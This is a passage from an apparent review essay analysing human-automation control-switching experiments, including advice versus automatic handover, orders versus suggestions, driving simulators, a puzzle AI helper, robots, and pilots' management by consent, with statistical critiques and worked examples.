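Students caught 95% of gauge events with automatic handover and under 90% with advice. The computer handled the gauges for much longer in the automatic version, and Montgomery doesn't specify whether events the computer reset count as caught, so the difference may not mean that advice made students less accurate.

If they do count, and if the computer missed none, the shares in the first table imply that the students' own accuracy was about 82% with self-switching, 82% with advice and 86% with automatic handover. Most of the apparent advantage of automatic handover would then come from the computer. The remaining four points may not reflect better human performance either. The computer took over the gauges when a student made errors on more than 10% of events, so the updates left to her were disproportionately those in which she was doing well.

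Crediting the computer's resets also removes most of the differences in total score. Under the three-task rule in the first experiment, people who switched control themselves scored 1,714 points, compared with 1,367 for those using the one-way automatic version. With the credit, the scores were 1,872 and 1,869. The same correction in the second experiment left no significant differences between switching methods. The designs differ in how they divided the work between person and computer, but the plant's overall performance gives little reason to prefer one of them.

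The results on mode errors are better evidence for advice, though weak. Montgomery counted an error each time a student tried to reset a gauge while the computer had control, then divided the total by the number of updates in automatic mode. In the first experiment, the error rate was 1.4% when students switched modes themselves, 6.1% when the computer only handed over control, and 9.4% when it switched in both directions. In the second experiment, the rate was again very low when students switched modes themselves (1.1%), and the rates with advice and automatic handover didn't differ significantly.

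Montgomery interprets the results to mean that people get confused when the computer switches control in both directions, and that pressing the key themselves keeps them aware of the mode. This is plausible, because someone who has just pressed a key to hand over the gauges has an extra reason to remember who has them.

But the second experiment had no two-way automatic version, so the inference depends on comparing different groups of students. It also relies on the absence of a significant difference as evidence that advice removed the extra errors, and 18 people may be too few to detect a difference. A chart of the second experiment's results, averaged over advice and automatic handover, has a scale that ends at 5%, and both averages in the first experiment were higher than that. The second group may have made fewer mode errors under any design.

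Rapid switching may also explain the errors. A student whose finger is already moving when the computer takes over the gauges will make an "error" without being confused for more than a moment, and shorter spells in automatic mode create more such moments per update. Montgomery doubts that rapid switching is the cause, because the rule based on the reservoirs alone should have switched more often yet produced no more errors. But without a count of switches, it is only a guess that this rule switched more often.

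The measure also detects confusion in only one direction. A student who wrongly believes the computer has the gauges will press nothing, and her mistake counts as a missed gauge event. With two-way automatic switching, students caught 87% of events, compared with 92.5% when the computer only handed over. The computer had the gauges for less time in the two-way version, which could explain the drop, but unnoticed returns could also explain part of it. If so, automatic returns do more harm than the mode-error rate suggests.

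### Orders and suggestions

Montgomery's automatic version differed from advice in two ways, because the computer both decided on the handover and carried it out. David Kaber and Jennifer Riley separated these acts in an experiment at Mississippi State University, which appears in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), a volume of conference papers. Their computer either suggested a change of control or ordered it, and in both cases the student made the switch. When the computer gave an order, it made the decision and the student carried it out, a combination that designers of automation seldom discuss.

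The students used two screens. On one, coloured squares moved towards the centre of a radar display, and the students had to eliminate them before they reached it or collided. Each square had its own reward and penalty. The students could eliminate the squares manually or use an automatic mode, in which the computer helped choose the targets and eliminated them itself. On the other screen, they corrected a pointer whenever it drifted out of the acceptable part of a gauge.

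The gauge task measured workload, on the assumption that people neglect a side task when the main one absorbs their attention. If a student's gauge score fell more than 20% below her practice level, the computer beeped three times and displayed a message telling her to use automation for the targets. When her score recovered, the computer told her to return to manual control. One group had to obey these messages, while the other could treat them as suggestions.

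Students under orders eliminated a larger share of the targets in manual mode than students who received suggestions, and they did better on the gauge in automatic mode. Kaber and Riley explain the first result by the effort of deciding. Students who received a suggestion had to consider whether to follow it, and they often disagreed with the computer, while students under orders could give the task their full attention. In the previous section's expected-loss comparison, this effort would add to the expected loss from asking.

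Their explanation of the gauge result undermines it as a measure of workload. The messages appeared on the gauge screen, so students who had to obey them watched that screen more closely and noticed more of the pointer's movements. A better gauge score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they had attention to spare. The same score also triggered the next message, so the two groups probably received different patterns of orders and suggestions.

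The experiment was also very small. Kaber and Riley recruited ten students but used four of them to set the 20% limit, which left six to compare across two groups. With so few students, one unusual person could account for much of any difference between the groups.

Four years later, a master's thesis supervised by Kaber reached a different result. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested 40 novices on a simulated air traffic control task, again with a gauge task whose score triggered changes of control. Except for a control group without automation, each person completed one trial in which the computer suggested changes and one in which it mandated them. During automated periods, people performed significantly better on the air traffic task when the computer had suggested automation than when it had mandated it.

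Clamann had expected the answer to depend on what the computer took over. Each person received one of four kinds of help, which correspond to four stages in handling information. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), which Clamann also worked on, tested only mandated changes, but its version of the task gives an idea of what these kinds of help involve. The controller had to find aircraft through a small movable window on a mostly hidden radar display, open a communication link with each one and then issue a landing clearance.

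| What the computer takes over | Form of help in the 2002 task |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Moves the window across the display and can lock on to aircraft |
| Analysing information | Lists all aircraft with their speed, distance and risk of collision |
| Deciding | Sorts the aircraft by priority |
| Acting | Issues the clearance itself once the link is open |

Clamann predicted that mandates would work better for help with analysis and decisions, because those tasks already demand a lot of thought and judging a suggestion adds to it, and that suggestions would work better for help with gathering information and acting. The prediction follows from Kaber and Riley's account of why suggestions hurt. Clamann found no evidence for this, as the advantage of suggestions didn't depend on the kind of help.

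That counts only somewhat against the idea that deciding whether to accept a suggestion is a serious burden. If Clamann divided the participants evenly, each kind of help had eight people, and an experiment of that size could easily miss an interaction. The 2002 experiment used eight per group, and its results suggest that people adapt better to the computer switching its help on and off when the help is with gathering information or taking action than when it is with analysis or decisions. So the kind of help can matter a good deal, even if it didn't change how suggestions compared with mandates.

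### How averages by mode can mislead

Kaber and Riley's results seem to favour orders, and Clamann's seem to favour suggestions, but they concern different parts of the session. Kaber and Riley's students did better on the main task under orders while they were in manual mode, whereas Clamann's did better with suggestions while they were in automatic mode. The same cause could produce both patterns without anyone performing the task better or worse.

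When people can refuse a switch, their choices also affect which moments are manual and which are automated. In an invented example, a 20-minute session has 12 easy minutes and 8 hard ones. In the easy minutes, a controller clears 80% of the aircraft manually and 90% with automation. In the hard minutes, she clears 50% manually and 70% with automation. These numbers are the same whether the computer orders a switch or suggests it.

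When the computer orders the changes, she uses automation in all the hard minutes and manual control in all the easy ones. When it only suggests them, she refuses automation in four of the hard minutes, then keeps it in four of the easy ones despite the suggestion to take back control.

| Design | Manual minutes | Automated minutes | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 80% | 70% | 76% |
| Suggestions | 70% | 80% | 74% |

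A researcher who looked only at the manual minutes would conclude that orders are better, as Kaber and Riley did, but one who looked only at the automated minutes would agree with Clamann. Over the whole session, orders are slightly better here because the controller refused automation in the minutes when it would have helped most. If the controller had refused at different times, suggestions could have been better. An average over the whole session is the fairer test of the two designs because it isn't affected by how people distribute the easy and hard minutes between modes.

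This doesn't prove that sorting explains either result. People may really have performed better in Clamann's automated periods because they had agreed to the automation and were ready for it. The example leaves out the benefit of being ready for a change, which is reasonable to expect from a suggestion.

### Which recommendations people accept

Acceptance rates for each direction would show how much sorting took place, but Kaber and Riley don't report them, and Clamann's abstract doesn't include them. Montgomery doesn't report how many tones the students obeyed or how often the label reached red, although each change of colour marked a refusal.

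Kaber and Riley nonetheless infer from the performance data that people who received suggestions paid more attention to suggestions to automate than to suggestions to take back control. They think a suggestion to automate confirmed what students already wanted to do, while a suggestion to take back control seemed pointless to students who were managing well with the computer's help. They find this troubling because such people may not realise that they are losing touch with the task. If this inference is right, people who are advised to switch do less of the task themselves than they would if the computer switched control automatically in both directions.

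Montgomery's figures are weak evidence for the opposite. In the two-state model from the previous section, the estimates of 46 updates with advice and 48 to 57 with two-way automatic switching would mean that students accepted recommendations to hand over control about 0.6 to 0.9 times as readily as recommendations to take it back. The exact ratio is unreliable because the calculation assumes that students never switched unprompted, although they were free to do so.

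The incentives may explain the disagreement. Montgomery's students earned points for gauges they reset themselves but none for gauges the computer reset. In Kaber and Riley's task, both groups eliminated more targets with automation than without it, so a student who wanted a good result had reason to hand over control and leave it with the automation. Each group may have more readily accepted advice that helped its score. If so, people's willingness to accept a change of control would depend on how each mode affects their score, and an experimenter could raise or lower control share by changing the scoring rules alone.

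## Experiments that compare switching by the person with switching by the machine

Advice about control lies between two simpler designs, one in which the person switches unprompted and one in which the machine switches by itself. Comparing these two extremes suggests how much difference advice could make. If people keep about the same share of the task under both and do it about equally well, advice probably doesn't matter much. In Montgomery's gauge task, the two extremes gave very different results, and the results with advice fell in between.

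Advice doesn't have to fall in between, though. In the two-state model, suppose that the person also hands over unprompted $h$ times per hour of manual control, and takes back unprompted $g$ times per hour of automatic control. The ratio of human time to machine time is then

$$\frac{H}{1-H} = \frac{g+qb}{h+pa}$$

Setting $p$ and $q$ to 0 gives self-switching, and setting both to 1 gives automatic switching. With $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $g = h = 0.5$, the person's share is 50% under self-switching and 37.5% under automatic switching. Someone who accepts 90% of recommendations to hand over but only 30% of those to take back has a share of 26%, and swapping the two acceptance rates raises it to 56%. Both fall outside the range from 37.5% to 50%. The share with recommendations is sure to lie between the shares under self-switching and automatic switching only if people accept recommendations equally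 readily in both directions and their unprompted switching stays the same.

### Steering settings on a known road

Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, studied changes in steering gain, which determines how far the front wheels turn for a given movement of the steering wheel. The driver keeps steering throughout. High gain reduces effort in sharp curves but makes it harder to hold a straight line at high speed.

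Twenty-four drivers, all in their twenties except one who was 30, covered 14 kilometres in a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h. They wove through slower cars, followed an empty straight road and then drove through curves. Each driver did this with low gain throughout, with high gain throughout, with a car that changed the gain at three preset places, and with buttons for changing it themselves. They couldn't reverse the car's changes.

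The drivers with buttons also saw an arrow on the dashboard that recommended the other setting at the places where the car would have switched. Melman and colleagues included it so that drivers would have the same information in both versions. The experiment therefore compares advice with automatic switching, using the same trigger in both directions, which Montgomery's second experiment did not do.

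Most drivers used the recommended setting most of the time, but they didn't always follow the arrow. They switched 5.5 times per drive on average, compared with three for the car. About ten drivers switched to high gain ahead of the curves, before the arrow appeared. About five stayed in high gain long after the arrow had recommended low, and one drove all the curves in low gain.

In the curves, drivers stayed in lane better and reported less effort when the car did the switching. Neither their effort while overtaking nor their overall workload differed significantly between the two versions. Melman and colleagues think drivers did worse with the buttons in the curves because some were in the wrong setting and choosing when to press took effort. These two problems correspond to the losses from missed switches and from asking in the earlier expected-loss comparison.

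The experiment also favoured the car. The researchers had built the road and chosen where the switches would happen, so the car's switches were nearly always right. Drivers had almost no wrong proposals to refuse, so their judgment could help very little. An experiment in which the car sometimes misread the road would have better tested whether drivers should make the decision.

Even with such a reliable car, 13 drivers said they would rather change the setting themselves and 11 preferred to leave it to the car. Automatic switching divided drivers more than the buttons did. Twelve drivers ranked it first of the four versions and ten ranked it third or fourth, while only four ranked the buttons that low. Drivers who liked fixed low gain tended to choose low gain when they had buttons, so the buttons suited people whose preferences differed from the designers' choice.

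Less suitable triggers can reverse the result for workload. Melman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which switching based on people's performance produced a higher workload than switching at set events or switching by the person, perhaps because the performance trigger fired too rarely. In another experiment, participants found the machine's criteria confusing or inappropriate and reported a higher workload than when they set the level of automation themselves. An experiment meant to compare switching by the person with switching by the machine can easily end up testing one particular trigger.

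### One trigger used in opposite directions

An experiment with distracted drivers shows how much the machine's rule for switching control matters. In *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) had 31 people steer a simulated car at a fixed 70 km/h. Six times in a drive of just under six minutes, a beep signalled them to change a CD in a player beside the screen. An eye tracker registered when they looked away from the road.

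In the "backup" version, the driver steered until she had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the automation took over. In the "forced" version, the automation steered first, and the driver had to take over once she had looked away for 1.5 seconds. In both versions, about 4.5 seconds of looking at the screen restored the original mode. The driver could change the mode only by moving her eyes. A third version had no automation.

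| Median result, except for shares and preferences | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of steering time | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, only while the driver steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Score on the CD task, out of 10 | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
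| Workload, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

Cabrall and colleagues point out that carmakers often return control to a driver who has stopped supervising the automation, so the forced version is realistic, even if it sounds perverse. It had the best average lane-keeping. It also had the largest single deviations, but they weren't significantly larger than in manual driving.

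The average is good mostly because the driver did little of the steering. The automation kept the car almost exactly in the centre, so the average error is roughly the driver's share of the steering multiplied by her error while steering. This gives 0.24 × 0.71 = 0.17 metres for the forced version and 0.78 × 0.42 = 0.33 metres for backup, both very close to the measured values. Almost any design would therefore score well on average lane-keeping if it left the driver little enough to do.

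The driver's error while steering isn't a fair measure either, for the same reason as in the comparison of orders and suggestions. Under backup, the automation took over during most of her distracted moments, whereas under forced switching she steered mainly when she was distracted. Cabrall and colleagues suggest other causes for the gap between 0.42 and 0.71 metres. Under backup, the automation left the car well centred when it returned control. Under forced switching, the physical steering wheel was often off-centre when control returned, and the car's steering jumped to match it.

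Drivers also adapted to the automation. They looked away from the road more under backup than in manual driving, which fits their higher scores on the CD task. Even under the forced version, which was meant to discourage inattention, they seemed to look away slightly more than in manual driving. The expected-loss comparison leaves out these changes in behaviour.

No version let drivers switch for themselves, so the experiment can't show whether the person or the machine should make the switch. Three of the 13 drivers who left comments said they would have liked to do it themselves. Both automatic versions used the same eye tracker and the same 1.5-second limit, yet drivers preferred one to the other by 22 to 1. Automatic designs differ from each other at least as much as they differ from designs that only recommend a switch.

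### Help on request or after a pause

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean comparison of the two extremes. Its 66 participants, recruited online, played Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a red one can leave. They were divided into three groups of 22. One group had no help. The "button" group could ask an AI to make a chosen number of moves. The "timer" group decided before each puzzle how long a pause should trigger help and how many moves the AI should then make.

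In both groups with help, the AI took over the board, followed the shortest route to a solution and stopped early if the player clicked a button. With the timer, selecting or moving a car restarted the countdown. The player chose the rule but couldn't change it during the puzzle, so the timer combined the player's control over the rule with automatic switching.

Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent a second and by another five cents for every AI move. Players received their average remaining budget as a bonus. An AI move also took up to a second, so it was worth buying only if the player would have needed about six seconds or more to make the same progress.

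The two kinds of switching led to similar use of the AI. Players received help in 77 of 110 puzzles with the button and 75 of 109 with the timer. In those puzzles, the AI made an average of 24 moves with the button and 21 with the timer, which isn't a significant difference. Spending and progress on the puzzles were also similar. The timer group paused longer before help arrived, 7.3 seconds compared with 4.7, and the extra wait cost them between two and three cents each time.

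Players with either version of help wasted fewer moves than players without help, but made no more progress overall. Players without help also kept more of their budget than the timer group did. They kept more than the button group too, but that difference wasn't significant. Many players evidently bought help that wasn't worth its price, whether the player or the machine triggered it.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the timer gave people a better experience of the AI despite equal performance. On a seven-point scale, the timer group rated the AI's helpfulness 5.0 and the quality of its help 4.8, and the button group rated them 4.1 and 3.8. Neither difference between the groups was significant in a direct comparison. Both were significant after adjusting for the amount of help people had used or for their progress, but not after adjusting for their remaining budget.

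These adjustments are questionable because the type of switching may affect how much help people use and how far they get. Adjusting for such factors may hide part of the effect of the type of switching or create a difference that it didn't cause. The researchers also ran 15 adjusted comparisons, of which four were significant. The timer may well be more pleasant to use, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two groups performed about equally.

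Each person tried only one version, and some wished for the other. One player with the button wanted the AI to offer a suggestion after a period of indecision, and one with the timer wanted a button. In the group without help, ten of the twelve people who planned their moves systematically said they would prefer help on request. Five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted help after failed attempts. The better trigger may depend on how a person approaches the task, since a planner can be making progress during a long pause.

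### Conflicts for control

If the person and the machine can both switch control, each can undo the other's switch. Roboticists call this a *conflict for control*. Suppose an operator is steering a remote robot slowly around rubble. The robot's detector registers only the slow progress, so the robot takes over. The operator takes control back and continues slowly, which triggers the detector again.

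Let $t_M$ be the time the machine waits before reversing the person's switch, and $t_H$ the time the person needs to notice and reverse the machine's. While the conflict lasts,

$$\text{person's share} = \frac{t_M}{t_M+t_H}$$

In an invented example, if the robot waits 2 seconds before taking control and the operator needs 6 seconds to take it back, she is in control 25% of the time and control changes hands 15 times a minute. The two have equal rights to switch, but the robot has control most of the time because it acts faster. If the robot had to wait 54 seconds, her share would rise to 90% and the switches would fall to two a minute. The formula shows why a right to take control back may be worth little without a limit on how soon the machine can reverse it.

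People can experience something similar even when the mode doesn't change. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system for telepresence robots, which carry a camera so that a distant user can look around. The user could steer the robot off its planned path, but it went back as soon as she stopped steering. Participants complained of "fighting against the robot".

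The researchers therefore built a version in which the user's input had a longer-lasting effect. The user marked a point to the left or right of the robot, and the planner lowered its penalty for travelling through that area. The robot kept driving throughout and tended to choose a path through the area while still avoiding known obstacles. The researchers compared this blended control with switching, in which the robot drove itself unless the user took over with a joystick.

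Two groups of 20 people wore virtual-reality headsets and guided a simulated robot through a forest with a one-second delay. The robot couldn't detect pools of toxic waste, so the users had to keep it away from them. The second group also had to spot and identify animals.

| | Blended, group 1 | Switching, group 1 | Blended, group 2 | Switching, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
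| Exposure to toxic waste | 55.4 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Time to finish, seconds | 283 | 287 | 324 | 335 |
| Users who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

None of these differences is significant. Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated how strongly the data supported there being no difference, and found at least moderate support on every measure except the second group's exposure to toxic waste. That exposure was lower with blended control but varied too much to show whether the designs differed. People felt about equally in control with both designs.

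This makes blended control a reasonable alternative to switching, but it doesn't show that the redesign ended the fighting, because neither group tried the old system. The sample also leaves out 12 people who couldn't finish both drives without taking off the headset. Some users said switching gave them less motion sickness, so leaving out those who felt worst may have hidden a difference.

### An agent that decides when to ask

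*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the Technical University of Darmstadt on an AI agent that adjusts its own autonomy. The agent could question a person's command once, and then had to obey unless the person accepted its alternative, so a conflict couldn't go on for long.

Fifty people each played three eight-minute rounds of a computer game in which a person and a robot sort deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the robot could fetch the labels for them. Ten people worked with each of five versions of the robot:

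- with no autonomy, it waited for commands;
- with low autonomy, it asked what to do;
- with moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for a yes;
- with high autonomy, it acted and then informed the person;
- the adaptive robot moved between these levels by itself.

The adaptive robot brought a label if it was confident that the person needed it, asked for approval if it was moderately confident, and asked what to do if it was unsure. In effect, the robot decided whether to leave each decision to the person. No version let people set the level of automation themselves, though they could give commands at any time.

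Teams with the adaptive robot scored 220 points on average, and the other four averages ranged from 197 to 211. The paper describes the adaptive robot's teams as the best performers, but none of the differences in score was significant. Teams with the adaptive or highly autonomous robot did accept significantly more deliveries than the others, because the robot could answer the door without waiting for permission.

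People accepted 65.6% of the moderate robot's suggestions but only 41.6% of the adaptive robot's. More frequent suggestions don't explain the lower rate, because the adaptive robot made just over half as many. A more likely reason is that it did the obvious jobs without asking, which left only suggestions about doubtful labels and requests for the person to change what they were doing. Participants particularly disliked those requests. The highly autonomous robot made only requests of this kind, and people answered just 15% of them.

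Acceptance rates can therefore fall as a machine gets better at deciding what to ask about. A designer could get a high rate by having the robot request permission only for jobs that nobody would refuse. The effort of answering also matters. Players had to move a hand from the keyboard to the mouse to reply, and some said this made them less willing to respond.

### What precedes a person's own switch

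A machine that recommends changes of control could make better recommendations if it could detect when people want to change. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in a form of chess that splits each move into two choices. At every turn, the player could be the "brain", who chooses the type of piece and lets the AI move it, or the "hand", who moves a piece of the type the AI has chosen. The machine never switched modes or recommended a switch.

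Eight players from a chess club each played one full game with the same AI partner. The abstract reports over 400 "mode-switching decisions", but this figure includes choices to stay in the same mode. Of the 381 choices the researchers analysed, 133 (35%) were switches, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that players rarely changed modes.

Before a switch, players' eyes moved more widely and less predictably over the board. The positions were also slightly more fragile, meaning that more depended on the next move. Players looked slightly more surprised, but this difference fell just short of significance. Their moves after switching were worse by about a tenth of a pawn, according to a strong chess program. Difficult positions could lead to both more switches and worse moves, so this doesn't show that switching harms play.

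In interviews, many players said they became the hand when they faced too many options, so that the AI would narrow them down. They became the brain when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder. Because difficult positions could prompt a switch in either direction, a detector that measured only difficulty might predict a switch without indicating which mode to recommend.

The researchers trained a model to predict, once a second, whether the player was about to switch. Using gaze, facial expression and other behaviour, the model was right 60.5% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines the fraction of predicted switches that happened with the fraction of actual switches that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1. Adding information about the chess position raised accuracy to 64.7% but lowered F1 to 0.63.

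Simple guesses give a rough baseline for judging the model. Its data came from seven players, excluding one whose gaze recordings were unreliable, and 128 of their 361 choices were switches. Always predicting "no switch" would have been right for 65% of the choices. Always predicting a switch would have an F1 of 0.52 if 35% of the one-second samples preceded a switch, and 0.67 if half did. The true share of samples could differ from 35% because slow decisions supply more samples than quick ones. The model may have found a real signal, but the signal is too weak to be a basis for handing over control.

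The 381 choices also came from only eight people, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. The statistical tests treat every choice as independent, so one restless player who both looked around and switched a lot could produce much of the link between the two. The longest game, at 115 moves, must have supplied at least a fifth of the data. The researchers tested the model on different stretches of the same games, which doesn't show that it would work for a new player. Only three of the eight participants behaved in line with the role preference they had stated before playing, so asking people in advance would not have been a good substitute for watching them.

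### Why the shares cannot be pooled

The results of these experiments are more consistent for performance than for control. Whether the person or the machine switched made a clear difference in the two driving simulators, where the automation had a reliable trigger and steered well or chose the right setting. It hardly affected overall performance in the puzzle, the telepresence task and the office game. Preferences were often split almost evenly (13 to 11, 11 to 9 and 10 to 10), so a design that most people like may still be wrong for nearly half of users.

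It would be convenient to average people's control shares across the experiments, but the figures describe different things.

| Experiment | What the person or the machine controls | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Melman and colleagues | The steering setting | Drivers steered 100% of the time in every version |
| Cabrall and colleagues | Steering | Drivers steered 78% or 24% of the time, depending on the rule |
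| Luo and colleagues | Moves in a puzzle | The AI made 24 or 21 moves per puzzle with help |
| Nargund and colleagues | The piece or the move | Players took each role on about half of the turns |
| Salikutluk and colleagues | The robot's next job | People gave 16 to 31 commands per round |

The experimenters largely determined the result even where the measure is time. Drivers with backup automation steered 78% of the time because they had six CDs to change. If they had had twelve, and had spent the same time in automatic mode for each, they would have steered about 56% of the time. The price of an AI move in the puzzle probably had a similar influence on how many moves people bought.

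People's own choices vary just as much between tasks. Salikutluk and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing electricity tariffs in which half of the participants moved to a semi-autonomous setting, the rest kept the lowest level of autonomy and nobody chose full autonomy. In an earlier experiment described by Melman and colleagues, operators who could set the level themselves often chose the highest. Since an average of the two would describe neither group, it is more informative to look at how the share changes between designs within the same task. Among these experiments, only the gauge task measured that change for self-switching, advice and automatic handover together.

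## What people want from consent and whether their consent is informed

### What pilots and wheelchair users prefer

Participants in several of the experiments above split almost evenly over who should switch. But when Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about cockpit automation in general, the pilots strongly preferred management by consent, where the automation needs their approval before it acts, to management by exception or full automation. The reason they gave most often was control.

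Pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception, where they have only a veto, when time pressure or workload was high or the task wasn't critical. This fits Rouse's argument that an overloaded person shouldn't have to initiate the help. It doesn't show which approach pilots would prefer in Inagaki's case of an engine failure just before V1, because that decision is both urgent and critical, and they prefer exception for urgent tasks but consent for critical ones.

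The pilots had reasons to be wary. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Both can be true of one cockpit if a pilot can disengage the autopilot by accident but has to search through a computer's menus to change the automation's plan. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that over 75% of pilots' problems with overriding concerned reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control. In some situations, such as a landing in very poor visibility, humans cannot fly the aircraft manually, so a pilot who disagrees with the automation has to give it new instructions.

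Pilots are also responsible for what happens to the aircraft. Olson describes a "double bind" in which someone is responsible for a system but lacks the authority to control it fully. A pilot who expects to take the blame has good reason to want to be asked before the automation makes a change.

People who would use automation for everyday tasks can feel the same way. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked ten people to prepare popcorn with a robotic arm by filling a cup with kernels, pouring them into a jug and putting the lid on. In the first run, they steered the arm roughly into place with a joystick, then touched a circle on a screen to let software make the fine movements. In the second run, they did everything with the joystick.

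Joystick control was more mentally demanding and succeeded less often, but participants preferred it. They said it gave them more freedom and a greater sense of accomplishment. Their usability ratings for the two versions didn't differ significantly.

In a third run, participants could hand over control at any point by asking a researcher, who acted as the robot's software. Seven of the ten did so. Three had trouble seeing the objects or judging distances, one gave up after several attempts, one was tired, and one worried that the arm was getting tangled. The requests came at every stage of the task, so a machine that offered help only at preset stages would often have done so at the wrong time. Four people also asked for information, such as how close the gripper was to an object, and advice about the task could sometimes have made a change of control unnecessary.

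Ten people are too few to represent wheelchair users. Styler and colleagues also recruited them at a sports event for veterans, which may attract people who particularly value independence. Eight of the ten could already drink from a cup without help. Someone who needed the arm at every meal might tire of the joystick. Styler and colleagues cite an experienced user who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes.

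### Pilots who approved the wrong action

Management by consent protects people only if they can recognise a proposal they should refuse. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions on matters such as route and altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict between what the pilot should have wanted and what the automation would do if the pilot agreed.

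The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define in more detail:

- In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a regulation or another limit on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more than he expects, or carries it out in a way he doesn't want.

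Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead. They did worse under time pressure and particularly badly with implementation conflicts. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

This last result follows from how pilots monitor automation. They used to scan all their instruments, but in highly automated cockpits they tend to check particular displays to confirm that an expected change has happened. When the automation does too little, the pilot can see that the expected change is missing. But if it does everything the pilot expects and something else as well, every check succeeds, and the extra action shows up only where the pilot has no reason to look.

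Olson gives the example of a runway change. The flight management computer stores the planned route and limits on the aircraft's altitude at points along it. When the pilot enters a new runway, some of these computers delete the altitude limits, because the designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which requires a new descent plan. But if air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the old limits still apply. The pilot sees the correct new runway on the display, doesn't notice that the limits are gone, and may then violate one of them.

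In one case, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The share of all pilots who missed it may have been higher, since that figure excludes any who never opened the page. Olson and Sarter also compared text displays of clearances with graphic ones. They attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation in general and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

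Carrying out an action by hand can help people notice that it is wrong. Olson describes a system that loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot. A pilot who enters the altitude by hand has another chance to compare it with the current one.

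This is a reason to prefer level 4 on Sheridan's scale, where the person carries out the suggestion, over level 5, where the person only approves it. But carrying it out takes more time, and time pressure also made pilots miss conflicts.

According to Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in automation. Pilots who trust the controller presumably check clearances less. The effect of low trust in automation is harder to explain, since distrust should make people check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so know less about what it will do. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current aircraft were the least likely to notice that the automation was misbehaving. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training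 but didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it.

The pilots were probably better at catching conflicts in the simulator than they would be on real flights. Every simulated descent contained a conflict, so anyone who had caught one or two had reason to look for more, whereas a pilot on an ordinary flight may approve hundreds of harmless clearances in a row. However, a real crew might be more likely to catch a conflict in other respects, because it has two pilots and a mistake can kill them.

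The pilots were approving actions in the task rather than changes of control, but accepting a clearance resembles handing over control. In both cases, the person gives a short answer and the automation then takes a series of actions that the question didn't list. Approval prompts in AI agents have the same problem, because one click can permit many steps.

### When consent protects better than a veto

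If pilots often approve actions that they should refuse, it might seem that they would lose little by having only a veto. The comparison turns on a different kind of failure. Suppose that the automation proposes a wrong action. Let $m$ be the probability that the pilot looks at the proposal in time, and $d$ the probability that he notices the problem once he has looked. Under consent, the wrong action goes ahead if he looks, sees no problem and approves. Under exception, it goes ahead unless he looks and sees the problem:

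$$P_{\text{consent}} = m(1-d), \qquad P_{\text{exception}} = 1 - md$$

The difference between the two is $1-m$, which doesn't depend on $d$. With invented values of $m = 0.9$ and $d = 0.5$, the wrong action goes ahead 45% of the time under consent and 55% under exception. If $d$ falls to 0.2, the rates rise to 72% and 82%. Worse detection raises both rates by the same amount, so consent keeps its advantage of 10 percentage points.

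That advantage comes entirely from proposals the pilot didn't look at. Consent blocks those even when they are right, so it also stops 10% of the actions that should have gone ahead. Pilots who move towards exception when busy are choosing sensibly if they expect nearly all proposals to be right. But neither arrangement helps a pilot who looks at a bad proposal and sees nothing wrong with it.

The calculation assumes that pilots notice problems equally well under both arrangements. Being asked might make them look more carefully, or they might learn to say yes after answering many requests. People may also benefit from being asked even if they rarely refuse, since Clamann found that people did better with suggested automation than with mandated automation.

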